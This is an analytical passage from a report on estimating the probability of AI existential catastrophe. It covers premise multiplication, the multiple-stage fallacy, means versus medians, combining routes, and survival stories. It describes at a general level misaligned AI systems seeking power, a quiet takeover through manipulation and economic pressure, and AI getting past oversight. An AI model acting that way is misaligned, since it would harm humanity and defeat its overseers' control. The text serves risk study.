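Among the reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall probability, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares gave the highest, more than 77%. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the premise about difficulty and 0.5% to the one about disempowerment, and these two figures alone make his product about 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Soares used only three steps, giving 85% to APS systems arriving in time, 95% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 95% to everything after that. He merged the later premises because he thought only a narrow range of systems could do a trillion dollars of damage and still be weak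 enough for people to stop.

All these estimates are now out of date, especially those for the first premise. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. If a reader today gives the first premise 95% and keeps everyone's other figures, Carlsmith's product rises to 7.5% and Aschenbrenner's to 2%. The product for Wallace, a reviewer who had given the first premise only 10%, rises from 2% to 16%, which is higher than Carlsmith's. Wallace's total had been low because he expected the systems to arrive late, and he was not especially hopeful about what would follow. This substitution is crude, though, because someone who expected decades of further safety research might be less confident that the systems would be safe if they were due much sooner.

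Later estimates seldom come with premises attached. Scribner reports that Elon Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20% and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, with no breakdown in either case. An exception is *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, an essay from 2026 that uses a list of eleven claims drawn up by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Anyone who rejects doom has to accept at least one of them, for example that AGI isn't coming soon or that AI won't try to conquer the universe. Multiplying the probabilities gives 42.2%, up from 37.5% a year earlier. (The figure in the title is lower because it also gives weight to superforecasters' opinions.)

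### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises people never to reason this way. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of the six. By Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

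One mistake Yudkowsky describes is failing to update on the earlier stages. Suppose a man doubts that his sister's novel will ever reach the shops. She has to finish it, find an agent, find a publisher and get bookshops to stock it. He has read a patchy first chapter, and with that chapter in mind he gives each step 0.5, so his answer is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. But if she finishes the book, she has probably improved the first chapter too, and an agent is more likely to want it than he supposed. If an agent takes it on, a publisher probably will as well. Properly conditioned, his probabilities might be 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 25%. (These figures are illustrative.)

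The brother knew he was supposed to assume the earlier steps, but he didn't change his picture of his sister enough. Yudkowsky thinks this is hard to avoid, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through one. Similarly, a reader who trusts governments to act sensibly may give a low probability to AI causing a trillion dollars of damage. When she reaches the next premise, she should picture a world in which governments have already failed to prevent that damage, and trust them less.

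Conditioning can also lower a probability. A trillion-dollar disaster, for example, might frighten governments into acting together for the first time. Carlsmith weighed both effects when he gave 40% to disempowerment. He thought the world might respond effectively at that point, but that things would already be "looking dire". Conditioning usually raises the probability overall when a single hidden cause, such as weak institutions or sudden leaps in AI ability, makes several premises more likely at once.

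The second mistake is to avoid very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 0.9 can't give more than 35% to any argument with ten steps, even one she should find nearly certain. To match the markets on Trump's last two stages, a forecaster would have needed about 90% and 80%, which Yudkowsky notes would have sounded overconfident. A long list of premises doesn't force a low answer if each premise can get a high number. Eleven equal factors multiply to 42% if each is about 0.92.

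The third mistake is to treat an optional step as necessary. Carlsmith's step requiring a trillion dollars of damage may be an example. People who later discussed a computer model of his argument found that this step fit poorly with a quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure and do little visible harm until they have won. Someone who pictures only open conflict will give the step too low a probability or leave the quiet takeover out of her total.

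Silver's article is weak evidence that the method is at fault. It is one case, and Yudkowsky picked it when he could already see how it was turning out. He also concedes that a low initial probability might not have been crazy. Several readers objected to the name because a critic can use it to dismiss an estimate by counting its stages instead of finding a mistake. One reader quoted a participant in a forecasting tournament who recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Anyone who alleges the fallacy should therefore name the premise whose probability is too low and explain what the estimator failed to take into account.

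### Checks on the product

Carlsmith accepts that all three mistakes are possible, but replies that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Soares's 95% for everything after the first two steps illustrates Carlsmith's worry about short arguments, since it may or may not reflect careful thought about testing, early accidents, government action and the difficulty of holding power.

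One check is to compare the result with that of the three-premise version already described. Carlsmith gives its premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. But he says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the agreement is less reassuring. A stricter test is to write down an overall estimate before doing any multiplication. This can reveal a mismatch like Kokotajlo's, whose premises multiply to 44% although he put the overall probability at 65%. He may have set the probabilities of some premises too low or the total too high, or he may have counted catastrophes that the premises leave out.

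Another check is to reverse the wording, so that "there is a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build" becomes "there is a 60% chance that they won't be". The arithmetic is the same, since the probability of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is 1 minus the product. But if a person who was comfortable with 40% finds 60% too hopeful, she then knows that the phrasing had influenced her.

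Lifland thinks the report's framing lowers people's estimates, and that rewording individual premises would not fix this. The report asks how the world might reach a catastrophe, whereas he would ask how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions they can expect to win from. The difference matters because many companies and governments may build APS systems. Readers of the premises tend to imagine one system or group of systems and ask whether it would escape control, but safety requires that nobody deploys one that does. For illustration, if twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 64%, much higher than someone picturing a typical developer would be likely to guess.

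Carlsmith agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which no actor deploys such systems. He objected that asking for a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland's approach has its own bias. If someone lists ten things that must go right and gives each a probability of 0.9, she gets a 35% chance of survival, and her reluctance to go above 0.9 makes catastrophe look likely. Humanity came through earlier dangers without meeting any such list of conditions. It is worth making the estimate both ways and, if the answers are far apart, asking whether disaster or safety would result if nobody did anything unusual.

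Carlsmith also suggests splitting the argument into many more premises, to expose requirements hidden inside the existing ones, but he doesn't attempt it. Adding premises helps only if people can tell what would make each one true. *Are we locked into P(doom)* describes a similar attempt, in which the tree of conditions grew to more than a dozen points before work stalled over what its terms meant, such as whether an AI system that was merely indifferent to people counted as misaligned.

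### Ranges, means and medians

So far each premise has had a single probability, but few people would defend theirs to within ten percentage points. Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40% using low and high figures for his premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A narrow range has little effect on the result. With Carlsmith's figures for the other five premises, Priya's range of 0.4 to 0.5 gives between 5.1% and 6.4%. When the ranges are wide, the result depends on how one summarises them.

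Suppose a person thinks the right probability for each of two premises is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and learning the right figure for one wouldn't change her view of the other. Multiplying the two probabilities then gives 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The median of these products is 9% and the mean is 25%.

Her probability that both premises are true should be 25%. An insurer that covers 400 ventures, 100 for each of the four possibilities, should expect 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 claims, a quarter of the number of ventures. If it set its premiums by the median probability of 9%, it would collect only enough for 36 claims and go bankrupt. The same reasoning applies to a single venture when nobody knows which group it belongs to, just as an overall estimate had to be a weighted sum of the slow-progress and rapid-progress figures.

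The assumption of independence matters as well. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y,

where the *covariance* is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If both premises deserve 10% or both deserve 90%, the product is either 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41% instead of 25%.

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reaches a much lower figure than most by treating the range of possible answers differently. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. They gave probabilities for steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each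 step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The headline result, 1.6%, is the *geometric mean* of these products, a kind of average that very low values pull down strongly.

The simulation shows that one low answer is enough to make a product small. No later answer can make up for it, since even a step with a probability of 100% leaves the product unchanged. But this doesn't imply that the risk is 1.6%. With independent draws, the mean of the products should be close to 18.7%. Bates puts the simple average at perhaps 15%, and a reader of the results put it at 9.7%. All three are at least six times the headline figure of 1.6%.

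Bates argues that means can mislead, since the average person has slightly fewer than two legs but no shop should order trousers with 1.97 legs. The shop needs to know how many legs most customers have. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs to know how likely it is, and that estimate must include the unlikely cases in which the risk is very high.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations, and it suits that question better. In Scott Alexander's explanation, which Bates quotes, God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but finding none would be no surprise. The question there is how likely it is that no civilisations exist, which can't be worked out from the average number. With AI, the quantity being averaged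 is already the probability of the event in question.

Bates acknowledges a further problem, that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers to different steps are related. Those of Carlsmith's reviewers clearly are. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave high figures to nearly every step, and Thorstad gave very low ones to the steps that mattered most. Nine reviewers gave all six probabilities, and their nine products average 11%. If a computer picked each step's figure at random from the nine, the products would average only 5.6%. Mixing reviewers' answers therefore roughly halves the average, because it creates combinations that perhaps nobody holds, such as Kokotajlo's view of disempowerment with Thorstad's view of difficulty.

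A team of modellers who turned Carlsmith's argument into interactive software found the same gap between the mean and the median. As they widened the range around each of his six figures, the median probability of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moved. It would be strange if uncertainty about the figures lowered the risk, and the modellers concluded that the apparent fall was an illusion. They too treated the premises as independent, so their mean leaves out any tendency for the probabilities to be high together.

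Suppose the argument is reversed, so that survival depends on two safeguards both working, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 91%. The mean chance of catastrophe is 75%, the same as if both probabilities were fixed at 50%. To someone who relies on medians, extra doubt makes catastrophe look less likely when it requires several things to go wrong, and more likely when survival requires several things to go right. This is an illusion, since the mean doesn't change in either case.

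Medians are still useful for describing a group, because one extreme answer hardly affects them. But the medians for separate premises shouldn't be multiplied, because the person who gives the median answer on one premise often doesn't give it on the next. This is why the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, although their median answer to the whole question was 1%.

The width of a range matters most to someone who can learn more before acting. A risk of 10% might be a firm 10%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. A government that must decide today whether to pay for a precaution should treat the two alike if the precaution would remove the same share of the risk in every case. A study that could first show whether the risk was 1% or 19% might be worth paying for, because the result could change the decision.

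## Combining several routes to catastrophe or to safety

Carlsmith's six premises describe one route to catastrophe, in which misaligned AI systems seek power and get it. An estimate of the total risk must also include deliberate misuse, wars that AI makes worse, a gradual loss of control and any other route to catastrophe. Simply adding up the probabilities doesn't work, because the routes overlap and many depend on the same conditions.

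### What a detailed story can show

Gowers argues that people shouldn't dismiss the danger from AI, as they often do, because the story they hear about exactly how it would kill everyone is improbable. In Gowers's analogy, one can predict that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, will win a game without predicting the moves. Any particular sequence of moves is extremely unlikely, but a vast number of sequences end with Carlsen winning.

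Many individually unlikely catastrophes can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose there are a thousand scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and no two of them can both happen. Together they have a probability of 10%, and ruling one out lowers the total only to 9.99%. This is why Pinker's objection to the ending of *AI 2027* did so little to lower the estimate of overall risk.

The chess comparison is weaker as a reason to expect catastrophe. People are confident that Carlsen would win because they have seen thousands of his games and know that he is trying to win. Nobody has seen humanity compete with a superintelligence, and whether an AI system would be playing against us at all is disputed. The starting position matters too. If Carlsen began without his queen, a strong club player would probably beat him, and an AI system begins without an army or factories of its own. The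 comparison is therefore a reply to people who can't see how an AI system would defeat us, but it gives them no reason to expect a contest.

Gowers also points out that if several routes all need extensive robotics, their combined probability can't exceed the probability of that robotics. If someone gives extensive robotics a 15% chance of arriving by her deadline, even fifty such routes can't have a combined probability above 15%.

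### Adding routes that overlap

The probability that at least one of several routes happens is the probability of their *union*. It always lies between two bounds:

largest P(Rᵢ) ≤ P(R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ) ≤ P(R₁) + P(R₂) + … + P(Rₙ).

The total equals the lower bound if the other routes happen only in futures where the most probable one happens as well. It equals the upper bound if no two routes can happen together. For three routes with an illustrative 10% each, the total depends on how they are related:

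| Relation between the three routes | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| They happen together or not at all | 10% |
| All need a condition with a probability of 20%, and each then has an independent even chance | 17.5% |
| They are independent | 27% |
| No two can happen together | 30% |

If three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, because humanity has to avoid all three. Suppose instead that all three routes require the same condition, which has a 20% chance of holding, and that each route then has a 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the combined risk falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%, because none of them can happen in the 80% of futures where the condition is absent. The gap widens with more routes. With ten, the combined risk is about 65% if they are independent and just under 20% if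 they share the condition.

Few people can say how closely two routes are related, but there is an easier way to get the total. Take the routes in order and count each one only in futures where none of the earlier ones has happened:

P(R₁ or R₂ or R₃) = P(R₁) + P(R₂ and not R₁) + P(R₃ and neither R₁ nor R₂).

With the shared condition, the total is 10% + 5% + 2.5% = 17.5%. Each new route adds half as much as the one before, so a fourth would add only 1.25 percentage points.

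A shared condition limits the total risk only if every route needs it. Robotics is not such a condition, because an AI system without robots might pay or persuade people to do its physical work. Very capable AI is a safer choice, since nearly every route to existential catastrophe requires it. Someone who doubts that such AI will arrive in time should therefore lower her estimate for all those routes together.

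Reducing the risk from one route can also raise the risk from another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some dangers are reasons to control AI more tightly, such as by restricting access to the strongest models, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread AI more widely. Suppose misuse and a seizure of power each have a probability of 10% and can't both happen. If restricting access cuts misuse to 4% but raises the chance of a seizure to 14%, the total falls from 20% to 18%. Counting only the effect on misuse would give a total of 14%.

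### Two ways of dividing the routes

Sorting the routes into mutually exclusive categories removes the overlap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* does this with the five categories described earlier, which depend on who intended the killing. Some scenarios fit several categories, so Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman put each one in the first category that fits, starting with unintended killing and ending with killing that only an AI system intended. A massacre that both a government and its AI systems intended would count once, under states.

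Critch and Tsimerman class the killing of almost everyone as intentional if it results from an intention to kill *some* people. In their example for states, governments program their drone fleets to attack whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Each counterattack crosses another line, the leaders look weak if they back down, and the war spreads until almost nobody is left, though no government wanted that. In their example of unintended killing, robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters, landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and people starve.

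Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. A reader who supplied her own could add the five figures without counting any outcome twice, but the sum would understate the probability of existential catastrophe. It would leave out futures in which people survive without any control, as well as extinction through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman deliberately exclude.

She would also need to estimate each category as a whole, not just the story that illustrates it. Four of the five stories depend on huge numbers of robots or drones. In the fifth, small groups rehearse a worldwide attack inside simulated worlds. Gowers's limit therefore applies to those four stories, but a state that intended mass killing could instead use an engineered virus, which would require few robots or none.

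The two-term sum from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 analysis by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, came up briefly earlier. In full, it is

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without that catastrophe).

Here Q is the probability that humanity, after suffering a civilisation-scale catastrophe, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of influence over its future. Such a loss of influence could be gradual, with people handing decisions to AI systems one by one, each time for a good reason, until they can no longer take them back.

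This formula can help convert other people's forecasts into estimates of existential risk. The median expert on the forecasting panel described earlier gave a 10% chance, assuming rapid progress, that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Suppose someone accepts that figure, sets Q at 0.8 and assigns a 3% chance to existential catastrophe without deaths on that scale. Her total probability of existential catastrophe, also assuming rapid progress, is 10% × 0.2 + 3% = 5%. Only the 10% comes from the panel, and three of her five percentage points come from outcomes that the panel's question didn't cover.

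Q can also mislead when considered alone. Suppose new precautions cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, mostly by preventing disasters that humanity would have recovered from, and cut the existential part of that risk from 2% to 1.5%. Q falls from 0.8 to about 0.63, which looks worse even though the world is safer.

The Sienickis estimate none of these quantities. They describe four causes of disaster, namely misaligned AI, human misuse, failures within organisations, and competition between developers or states. They warn that these causes are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. For instance, competition may weaken the safeguards that would have stopped a misaligned system, so adding the causes' separate probabilities would count some disasters twice.

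### Soares on the many ways to fail

Nate Soares, who gave the highest probability of catastrophe among Carlsmith's reviewers, thinks the number of routes to it is a strong reason for pessimism. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's model as an example of a *conjunctive* one, in which disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable condition. Soares's model is *disjunctive*. Any one of several conditions is enough, which makes disaster at least as probable as the most probable condition. Both models are simplifications, because a real disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

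Soares thinks most possible futures lead to ruin, and that humanity must get many things right to avoid it. There must be some way to use advanced AI to prevent disaster, and a leading developer must know of it and have time to carry it out. Researchers must solve alignment, which includes noticing every fatal problem early enough to fix it. The developer's managers must tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and must keep the technology from leaking. He has put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI alone at over 90% within our lifetimes. Similarly, *The Problem*, published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls human extinction "the default outcome" if governments do not halt development.

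Soares knows that multiplying the chances of getting each thing right would make survival look too unlikely, because a society able to solve one of these problems is probably better than he thinks at solving the others. He accepts that, however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competently humanity will act. This is the reverse of Gowers's argument about robotics, since one shared condition here limits how low the probability of survival can go. Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks such competence is unlikely, and he cites the American government's early mistakes over COVID-19 as evidence.

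One weakness of Soares's list is that it assumes a misaligned system would defeat us. A leak from a developer or a bad decision by its managers is fatal only if someone then deploys a misaligned system and nobody can stop it. Anyone who doubts this should lower her estimate for nearly every item at once. Soares concedes that some items can make up for others. A very good technical solution might save a badly run developer, so humanity may not need everything on the list.

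A long list of routes to catastrophe can inflate an estimate, just as a long list of premises can deflate one in the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose someone lists twelve independent routes and should give each a probability of 1%, for a total of about 11%. If 1% feels overconfident to her and she writes 5% for each instead, her total is 46%, though no single figure looks unreasonable. The two errors are closely related, because "any of these twelve things would destroy us" means the same as "we survive only if we avoid all twelve". The inflated version is harder to catch in conversation, where a speaker may say only that there are many ways to fail and leave the listener to imagine the total.

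### Four survival stories

Someone can also start from survival and ask how it might come about. Cappelen and colleagues, whose two-premise argument appeared earlier, think humanity could survive in four main ways:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
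- *Oversight.* Some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They treat these as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails) × P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail) × P(oversight fails | all three fail).

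Anyone who expects humanity to survive must be relying on at least one of the four survival stories, and each has its own difficulties. A sceptic therefore has to defend at least one of them, rather than just object that a story of destruction sounds speculative.

To keep people safe, a technical plateau would have to prevent more than superintelligence, since millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and many weapons, might be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. For a ban to work, rival countries would have to give up large rewards and keep to the agreement for a very long time. Accidents might persuade them, but countries have not banned the sources of air pollution, which kills about 7 million people a year.

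One argument for optimism about alignment is that AI would only need to be indifferent to us. However, indifferent systems would still compete with people for energy and materials, and if they left us alone, companies would go back to building more useful ones. The critic Rory Svarc objects that this conflict need not end in destruction, just as conflict between rival states need not. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because each can seriously harm the other, which people may be unable to do to a far more powerful AI.

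The problem with relying on oversight is that small risks of failure build up over time, and Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years. If oversight had an independent 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure within a thousand years would be 63%. This objection is much weaker for estimates that only cover the years to 2070.

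The calculation itself is simple. Cappelen and colleagues work through it for several imaginary people, each of whom gives a probability to every survival story on the assumption that the stories above it have failed:

| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
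| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the strong optimist. They also miscalculate the chance of destruction for a person who gives each story between 5% and 25%. They put the range at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

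They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together offer at most an 80% chance of survival. That leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so anyone who wants to keep the total risk below 5% must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is right, but optimists and pessimists disagree about whether 75% is too confident. Someone who is 90% confident in alignment or oversight gets a total risk of 2%, and only the difficulties described above could show that she is wrong. But few people would now put the chance of a plateau as high as 80%. If the moderate optimist lowers the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 10% and changes nothing else, the risk rises from 6.25% to 11.25%.

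It is easy to forget that each layer's chance of success should be conditional on the earlier layers failing. For example, the world might be equally likely to be competent, in which case each of four layers has an independent 80% chance of working, or incompetent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each layer then has a 50% chance overall, and someone who multiplied four failures at 50% would get 6.25%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 21%. Each failure is evidence that the world is incompetent, so the successive layers' chances of success are 50%, 32%, 24% and 21%. A shared weakness among layers of safety therefore makes catastrophe more likely than independence would suggest, whereas a shared condition made the total for several routes smaller.

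One layer of safety can also make another less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They don't recommend letting accidents happen, but someone who thinks a ban and excellent accident prevention are both likely should ask what would alarm governments enough to impose the ban.

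Their event also differs from existential catastrophe as defined here. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people fairly free in their personal lives. If permanent, that arrangement would be an existential catastrophe under this report's definition, so their method would need a stricter test of survival.

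### Missing stories and the two bounds

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (not Phan Minh Dung, whose work on argument graphs came up earlier) argues that the survival-story method tends to overestimate the risk because it treats every future outside the listed stories as a disaster. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them might be misaligned and beyond human control, yet none could take over because the others would stop it. Humans are in a similar position today, since no individual is strong enough to destroy humanity and large groups find it hard to agree to do so.

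Cappelen and colleagues classify such worlds under oversight, but Dung thinks they fit poorly there because no human is detecting or disabling anything. He adds that a fifth category for "all other ways of surviving" wouldn't solve the problem. It would formally complete the list, but nobody can estimate the probability of futures they haven't thought of.

In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add rival AI systems as a fifth survival story, though they aren't sure how much safety it offers. If the systems bargained with each other, the aligned ones might secure a share of the world's resources for people. If they fought, people might not survive, and misaligned systems might be stronger because they had given up no capability for safety.

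They also accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

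Still, a missed story changes the estimate much only if it is quite likely to save humanity. If the fifth story had a 20% chance of doing so after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%. To bring it down to 1%, the missed stories would need a combined chance of 84%.

Arguments for catastrophe, by contrast, can underestimate the risk, because they leave out any route that nobody thought of. Dung therefore proposes using both methods. The routes to catastrophe give a lower bound on the risk and the survival stories give an upper bound, provided that the probabilities within each list are sound. Both lists must also concern the same event and the same date, so Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 can't be paired with an upper bound of 6.25% that covers several thousand years.

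Suppose someone estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070, using illustrative figures. She gives 6% to catastrophe from power-seeking AI, 3% to misuse in futures without the first, and 2% to a gradual loss of control in futures with neither. These add up to a lower bound of 11%. She then gives the survival stories 10%, 10%, 50% and 50%, with rival AI systems included under the last one. The chance that they all fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, so her upper bound is about 20%. The nine points between the bounds belong to futures she hasn't placed in either list, and she can narrow the gap by thinking of more of these futures.

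If she had put the probability of alignment at 80%, her upper bound would have been 8%, below her lower bound of 11%, so at least one of her figures would have to be wrong. She might find that she had considered only AI systems that turn against their users, and had overlooked people who order obedient systems to kill.

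## Allowing for a mistaken argument and comparing other forecasts

Every estimate so far depends on the argument behind it. A person can use the right method, multiplying the probabilities of her premises and combining the routes without counting any outcome twice, and still be badly wrong because she misunderstood how AI systems acquire goals or made an arithmetic error. She can allow for this by estimating how likely her argument is to be mistaken and what probability she would give to existential catastrophe if it were. Other people's forecasts can help with the second estimate, although many rest on the same argument as hers.

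### The formula for unsound arguments

A risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. The probability a reader actually wants is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose someone's argument implies a 12% probability of catastrophe, and she thinks the argument is 70% likely to be sound. If it were unsound, she would put the probability at 3%, which is her *fallback* estimate. Her overall estimate should then be 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 3% = 9.3%.

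In the formula, "sound" means that the argument is a good basis for the estimate because it includes everything important and its probabilities are reasonable. In logic, a sound argument has true premises that guarantee its conclusion, so if Carlsmith's argument were sound in that sense, catastrophe would be certain. The 12% already allows for false premises. Someone who lowered the probability of every premise because she distrusted the whole argument, and then applied the formula, would count her distrust twice.

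Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in an argument's theory, model and calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions and masses of particular bodies, and calculates their paths. In an argument about AI, the theory would include general claims, such as that most goals give a system a reason to seek power. The model would be the list of premises or routes. The calculations can also be wrong, as one of Cappelen and colleagues' was.

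Mistakes are common in published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Arguments about machines that nobody has built yet are harder to check than published results like these, so a 30% chance of a serious mistake is plausible, though no data support that exact figure.

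### Very low and very high estimates

The correction matters most when the argument gives a tiny probability. In the main example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the report is flawed. Her probability should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

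The same thing happens to the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, Thorstad's 0.00002%. If his argument has a 99% chance of being sound and the fallback is 1%, the corrected figure is about 0.01%, or 500 times as high. The same correction lowers Carlsmith's original 5% only to 4.96%. Very high estimates are also sensitive to the correction, which lowers them. Suppose Yampolskiy's 99.99% rests on an argument that is 95% likely to be sound, with a fallback of 20%. The chance of doom falls only to 96%, but the chance of avoiding it rises from 0.01% to 4%.

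Doubt about an argument can lower a mid-range probability as easily as raise it, and it did lower the 12% estimate. But it almost always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any probability one would use if the argument were mistaken is higher.

A second argument can make an estimate less dependent on the first. If two arguments both led to an estimate of about 12%, and each had an independent 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be only 9%. Arguments about AI risk are rarely that independent, so the actual chance would usually be higher.

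### Where the fallback should come from

A fallback of zero would be a mistake, because refuting one argument does not make AI safe. A fallback of 50%, chosen because she would then know nothing, is no better. Anyone who gave each of ten unfamiliar technologies an independent 50% chance of destroying humanity would be 99.9% sure that at least one of them would do so. The extinction rate of mammal species is also an unsuitable fallback, for the reason given earlier.

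An estimator needs a fallback, the probability she would give if her argument were unsound. Other people's forecasts can help her choose one only if they didn't rely on the same argument. Suppose a group's average forecast is 8%. Half of its members accept her argument and give 13%, while the others reject it and give 3%. If the argument is unsound, the first half are wrong for the same reason she is, so her fallback should be close to 3%. If a forecast covers a different event or period from her own estimate, she must also adjust it.

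Another group's forecast deserves more weight if the forecasters were not selected for their views, if slightly different wording of the question would not have changed their answers much, and if they had information of their own. A good record on similar questions also helps. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so the closest substitute is a record of forecasting AI progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

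The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They made forecasts alone, discussed them with members of their own group, worked in mixed teams and then read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. These were the final medians for AI:

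| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe also includes a permanent loss of control that people survive, so each group's probability of existential catastrophe from AI should be at least as high as its probability of extinction from AI.

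Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups, and a later adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters also left them far apart. People who respect each other's judgement should usually move closer once they learn each other's estimates. These forecasters may have thought the other side's judgement was poor, or they may have started with such different views of how societies respond to danger that no single argument could bring them together. An outsider cannot tell from the disagreement which group was right.

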